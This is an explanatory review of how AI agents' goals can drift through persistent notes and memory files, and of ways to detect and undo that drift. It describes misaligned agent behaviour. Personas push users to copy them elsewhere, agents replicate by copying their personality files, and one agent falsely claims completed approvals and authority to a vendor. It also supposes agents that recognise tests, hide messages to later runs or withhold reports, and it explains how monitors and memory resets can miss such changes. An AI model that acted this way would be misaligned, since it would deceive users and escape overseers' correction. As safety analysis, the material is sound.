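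People can also carry an AI's text between runs. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted in conversations with users from about April 2025. Lopez traces almost all of them to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o. Many users formed a close, often romantic, relationship with the persona, which then began a project with them. One common project was sharing "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out the same kind of persona elsewhere. Users also moved personas to other companies' models, often at the AI's suggestion.

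CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which retells these cases, says that such projects developed in about 30% of them. Users also replied to one another with text copied from their chatbots, which let two AIs converse.

Spiral personas are evidence that a text prompt can carry a recognisable character from one model to another, and that requests for copies sometimes work. They are weaker evidence for Mallen's argument, because users chose what to post and may have supplied many of the persona's aims. The public cases are also the ones that spread, so they don't show how many similar personas disappeared when a conversation ended. A persona can also become common without planning to. If one character produces seeds and another doesn't, people will see more of the first even if neither wants to survive. The comparison with parasites allows for both planned and unplanned spread. *Persona Parasitology*,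 a follow-up that acknowledges important differences from biology, asks what the comparison would predict.

An agent with access to a computer could do the copying itself. *Personality Self-Replication*, by the pseudonymous writer Egg Syntax, describes a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and behaviour, then starts new agents with those files in their context. It doesn't need to steal any weights, because the new agents can run on a model that is already available. For OpenClaw's agent, the files would include SOUL.md and MEMORY.md.

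How much of the original agent's character would survive depends on what it copies. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in a simulated society of fifty agents. The researchers put the memories of an agent with an authoritarian persona into agents that kept their own personas, and put other agents' memories into the authoritarian one. On personality tests, both kinds of mixed agent scored between the originals. Copying only the persona file or only the memories might therefore preserve only part of the character. The choice of model also mattered, so the same files could produce a noticeably different agent on another company's model.

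The new agents would also need computing power that someone pays for. An agent might make several copies on a forgotten company account before anybody noticed the bill, but none on a closely watched account. As with notes, the number of agents would grow only if each one started, on average, more than one other that lasted long enough to do the same.

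## Can people detect and undo goal changes made through notes?

If the purchasing agent starts paying extra for speed because of a line in its notes, someone can find the line and delete it. They can also compare this week's notes with last week's, or restore an old copy. Developers can restore an old copy of a model's weights too, but they can't find the preference in the changed weights and delete it, because no particular number stands for speed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats text as the safer way for agents to learn during use because people can look for a changed goal in a text file, and remove the memories if the agent drifts too far from the version its developer tested.

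An experiment by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, suggests that deleting notes can have quite precise effects. They left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. The program cleared each agent's context every hour, so an agent could only keep what it learned by writing it in its files. One agent discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick, the agent built an average of two towers an hour instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased that belief from its files.

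These were techniques and beliefs rather than goals, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The agents also rarely deleted anything, so their files kept growing. A company with a year of notes would have much more to search, and might not know that anything was wrong.

### Notes that look harmless

A person may read a harmful line in an agent's notes without recognising it as harmful. In SEABench, the benchmark by Das and colleagues, one agent added "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source" to its standing instruction file, which looks like routine office procedure. The user later asked for an email telling a vendor coordinator that a record was still pending. The agent produced a long packet in which it claimed that internal approvals were complete and that it had authority to grant five-day extensions.

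An accurate memory can also cause trouble. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from the flat next door. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. A person reading the robot's record of the first visit would have had no reason to delete it.

*DriftGuard* (2026) argues that the content of a memory doesn't reveal whether it caused a change in behaviour, and tries to estimate how much each memory contributed to the change instead. A simple way to do this is to remove one note at a time and rerun the task, which takes 200 reruns for 200 notes. But if two notes both tell the agent to pay for speed, the other remains when either is removed, and the tester sees no change. Checking every pair would take 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 reruns. Removing half the notes at a time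 is quicker, but it can fail in the same way if the two notes are in different halves.

Developers can't find most of these effects before release, because the notes don't exist yet. They could test the model with an artificial memory as large as a real one. However, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that they may be unable to reproduce the long series of runs that creates a real memory, in which each run affects what later runs keep.

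Even a test with the real notes can miss a problem. In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that an unsafe change can lie dormant until some task activates it. If a note causes harm in 1% of tasks, a tester needs to run about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

### An agent with its old self-description back

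In April 2026, Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's self-description file also restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original description told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the new description, the agent handled repeated requests from a user who wanted speed and confidence, and chose which of these exchanges to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place.

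The agent answered five test questions in each condition, such as whether to release a software fix that had received only a quick check. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages for three of the five measures.

| Condition | Concise, decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
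| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change in style that remained was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

Someone who checked only the self-description would have thought the agent was back to normal, even though about two-thirds of the shift remained. The share depends on the measure; for awareness of uncertainty, the same calculation gives (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8), or about 94%.

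The experiment is small, with five questions, one small model and one judge model. But the gap between 2.0 and 5.4 is large for a seven-point scale, so the more serious doubt is about what caused it. One of the user's requests was to remember that speed and momentum mattered more to the team than completeness in a first response. An agent that reads this in its memory and keeps giving quick answers may just be doing what its user asked, in which case it has kept a belief about the user rather than a goal it acquired from the edited description.

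Tallam didn't test an agent that received the same requests under its original description. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the edit would have contributed nothing to the lasting change. A tester could also tell the restored agent that a new team has taken over and wants caution. If the agent then became careful again, it had probably been following the old team's preferences.

Tallam never deleted the memory, so the 68% also doesn't show that the change was hard to undo. Without the memory, the model would have had the same weights and text as in the first condition, so the agent's style should have returned to about 2.0. The result suggests only that restoring one file may not be enough if another file pushes the agent in the same direction.

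### What deletion leaves behind

Wiping all the notes is easy, but removing one influence while keeping the rest is harder. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), deleting the visible entry can leave traces in summaries, search indexes and copies. Suppose the purchasing agent writes "always put speed first" on Monday. On Tuesday, its summary includes "the team prefers next-day delivery", and on Wednesday it saves a program that sorts suppliers by delivery time. Deleting Monday's note would leave Tuesday's summary and Wednesday's program in place.

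*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measures such traces by planting a marker in an agent's memory, deleting it and then trying to get the agent to reproduce it. It measures leaks from the original conversations and from summaries separately. A preference is harder to track than a marker because its wording changes as the agent rewrites it. The memory security survey describes a benchmark that compares agents that saw some information before its deletion with agents that never saw it. The same comparison could work for goals. If the purchasing agent still pays more for speed after Monday's line is deleted than a copy that never had the line, something else is preserving the preference.

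Chen and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one route to succeed, while a repair has to cover every place where the influence could return. They found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from a bad memory or last once the agent starts learning again. *MemAudit* (2026) presents a method that finds and removes suspicious memories after harm has occurred, but acknowledges that the method may delete useful ones by mistake. The method targets memories that an attacker has poisoned, and a lesson the agent recorded in good faith but phrased too broadly might look less suspicious.

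### A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues tried to catch the notes' effects just before the agent answered, instead of searching the notes themselves. Their monitor reads the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 produces before answering. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, tracks each risky item, such as a bank detail or an unsupported claim, through that reasoning. It marks whether the item enters the plan for the answer, whether the agent corrects it and whether it comes back. A trained classifier then looks for suspicious sequences, and GPT 5.6 Sol checks whether the risk is still present in the latest plan. The monitor flags an answer only if the classifier and the check both give high enough scores.

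In the test, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (10%). It caught 90.0% of the harmful outputs from agents that had updated their instruction files and 88.9% from those that had updated their memory, but only 54.8% from those that had updated their tools and skills.

This gap makes sense. An agent that follows a note about including bank details has to plan to include them, and the plan appears in its reasoning. If the agent instead calls a tool that includes them automatically, its reasoning may contain only an ordinary decision to use the tool. Someone has to inspect the tool's code or output to find that fault.

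The false alarms could be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful outputs should be much rarer than the 41% in this test. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful. At the same rates, the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 960 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. A company could still use the monitor to choose which outputs a person or a second model should check.

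The monitor also requires readable reasoning. Das and colleagues couldn't use it on Grok 4.3, whose raw reasoning is encrypted, and GPT 5.6 Luna provides only short summaries. In Kimi's full reasoning, the share of risky items that remained active rose from 27.8% without self-updates to 46.6% with them. In Luna's summaries, the share fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.6%, even though the updates had also made Luna's agent less safe. Developers with access to the full reasoning could run such a monitor.

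Blocking an answer doesn't remove the note that led to it, so the next run may make the same mistake. A warning is therefore more useful if it also prompts someone to review the notes the agent read.

### Resets and separate memories

A reset can remove a change that nobody has noticed. Mallen points out that an agent that starts out well behaved can almost always go back to its initial state. If the company clears the purchasing agent's notes every 30 days, a bad note written at a random time lasts 15 days on average. With weekly resets it lasts three and a half days, but the agent has to relearn every week which suppliers are reliable. Restoring a dated copy of the notes loses less, if someone knows roughly when the bad change began.

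Tallam gives a rough formula for how hard it is to govern a part of an agent that can change:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here μ is how fast the part changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse changes to it, and o is how easily they can observe them, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Tallam chose values to illustrate the idea and didn't measure them. With these values, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and changeable weights 0.90. If regular backups raised memory's r from 0.35 to 0.95, its score would fall from 0.61 to about 0.05.

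That calculation is too optimistic if the agent has already acted on the note. A reset doesn't cancel a contract with a fast supplier, or remove the advice from a report that a later run will read. It also leaves the causes of the note in place, so an agent with the same weights, insurance forms and feedback may well write the same bad rule again.

Separate memories limit how far a bad note can spread. If the company divides its 1,000 branches among ten stores of notes, a note in one store directly reaches 100 branches instead of all 1,000. The company can also compare the stores, and a preference for speed that appears in only one of them would stand out. But a useful warning about a supplier also reaches only 100 branches, and agents using the other nine stores may have to learn it for themselves.

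Keeping the stores separate can also preserve mistakes. Cloos and colleagues found that different agents recorded different false beliefs, and they suggest sharing discoveries to correct them. One compromise would be to share checked facts about suppliers between the stores but keep priorities and self-descriptions separate. Someone would then have to decide which notes count as facts, which can be hard for a note like "prefer supplier B".

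### Comparison with a copy that has no memory

The company could give a sample of orders to a second copy of the model that has no notes and look at where the two copies disagree. This should reveal a large shift in priorities even if no single note looks suspicious. Repeating 5% of the work would add roughly 5% to the cost of running the agent.

A disagreement doesn't show which copy is right, though. The copy without notes may choose supplier A only because it doesn't know that A loses one order in five. The company would have to give both copies the facts about A before it could attribute the difference to a changed goal.

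A copy of the agent without memory can instead monitor the agent's actions. Because the copy never reads the agent's notes, they can't gradually change its goals. But it may miss a bad action, or object to a good one, when judging the action requires knowing about earlier events. Giving it the relevant notes would help it judge the action, but would also expose it to whatever influenced the agent.

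Mallen also suggests regularly asking the AI whether its memory shows signs of spreading bad values. This is easy to do and might work well for accidents such as an over-general rule. It is less dependable against a persuasive aim, because a model that comes to agree with the aim while reading it may choose not to report it. Simple statistics, such as how often runs refer to a note, don't depend on the model's cooperation, but they would also flag many harmless notes, because runs often refer to useful notes too.

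### Repeated tests during use

Testing an agent after deployment partly solves the problem with pre-release tests, because the tester can use the notes that have built up. Tallam recommends recording how the agent behaves at the start and comparing its later behavior with that record at intervals, rather than reviewing each edit alone. Otherwise small changes can add up unnoticed. If the purchasing agent pays 0.5% more for speed each week, it will never trigger an alarm set for weekly increases of 2%, but after a year it will be paying about 30% more.

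Tallam also thinks the timing of reviews should depend on the deepest part of the agent that can change. For an agent with fixed weights, that is its memory rather than its self-description. An agent that updates its memory every day can change a lot between yearly audits. But frequent tests are expensive, and Mallen notes that a developer's auditing team may already be busy with the next model.

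DeChant warns that an agent with memory might also learn to recognise the tests from patterns in when they happen or what they contain, and then avoid detection. The tester can reduce this risk by copying the agent's notes, testing the copy and deleting it afterwards, so that the working agent has no memory of the test. The test questions would still need to look like ordinary work.

### Who may change the notes?

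Human approval of edits to standing instruction files is probably the easiest safeguard to justify. These files are short, they affect every run, and a program can show a reviewer which words have changed. The reviewer would catch an agent that tried to write "keep choosing the lowest cost, whatever else you read" into its own instructions. The software that runs the agent has to enforce the approval rule, because a request to the agent works only if the agent complies. OpenClaw, for example, relies on such a request when it asks the agent to tell its user about changes to SOUL.md.

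Reviewing the edits of one assistant that proposes five a week takes a few minutes. For 1,000 such agents, at one minute per edit, it takes about 83 hours a week, and tired reviewers may start approving everything. Reviewers could also miss a line like the one about delegation thresholds. Requiring approval only for instruction files wouldn't have prevented the result in Tallam's experiment, where the influence remained in memory.

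DeChant proposes four principles for agents' memories of events:

- People should be able to interpret the memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- Users should be able to separate them from the rest of the system.
- The agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

Ordinary text files satisfy the first three fairly well, although a person can read a note without knowing its effect. The fourth would stop an agent from falsifying its record, for example to claim a reward for work it hadn't done. DeChant accepts that this partly conflicts with making memories easy for users to change. A program can reduce the conflict by giving users permissions that the agent doesn't have.

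Applying the fourth principle to every kind of note would prevent an agent from correcting a false belief or updating a lesson, and OpenClaw's design depends on the agent doing both. It would make more sense for the program to keep a record of events that the agent can't alter, and for the agent to write its lessons in a separate file. A reviewer who found the rule about always including insurance numbers could then trace it to the form that prompted it. The record would need limits, because DeChant also warns about agents retaining private information that their users want them to forget.

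Telling agents to treat their notes only as references is simpler than any of these safeguards, but it reversed only a little over a quarter of the effect in the tests by Shao and colleagues.

### Notes as a record for overseers

Memory can also make an agent easier to supervise. DeChant argues that people can't watch everything an agent does over a long task, so they will need records of its actions that they can search and ask questions about. People also need an accurate history of what the agent did to start explaining why it did it. And by choosing which memories an agent keeps, they could influence how it plans.

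DeChant adds that it is unusually easy to keep an agent from learning its own history. An agent with internet access can look up most public information, even if its developer left it out of training, but it can look up what happened in its own earlier runs only if someone has stored a record it can find.

The post on continual learning describes readable memory as a useful addition to monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions, because it gives an overview of what the agent knows. A commenter suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, and be harder to fake. This seems plausible for an agent that writes notes only for its own use. But if it learns that people judge it by those notes, it has a reason to write what they want to read. Mallen also thinks an agent might easily hide a message to later runs in innocent-looking text.

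Notes may be available when other evidence isn't. A company that uses someone else's model may be unable to see the model's full reasoning, but if the agent saves its notes on the company's computers, the company can read them and compare them with its purchase records.
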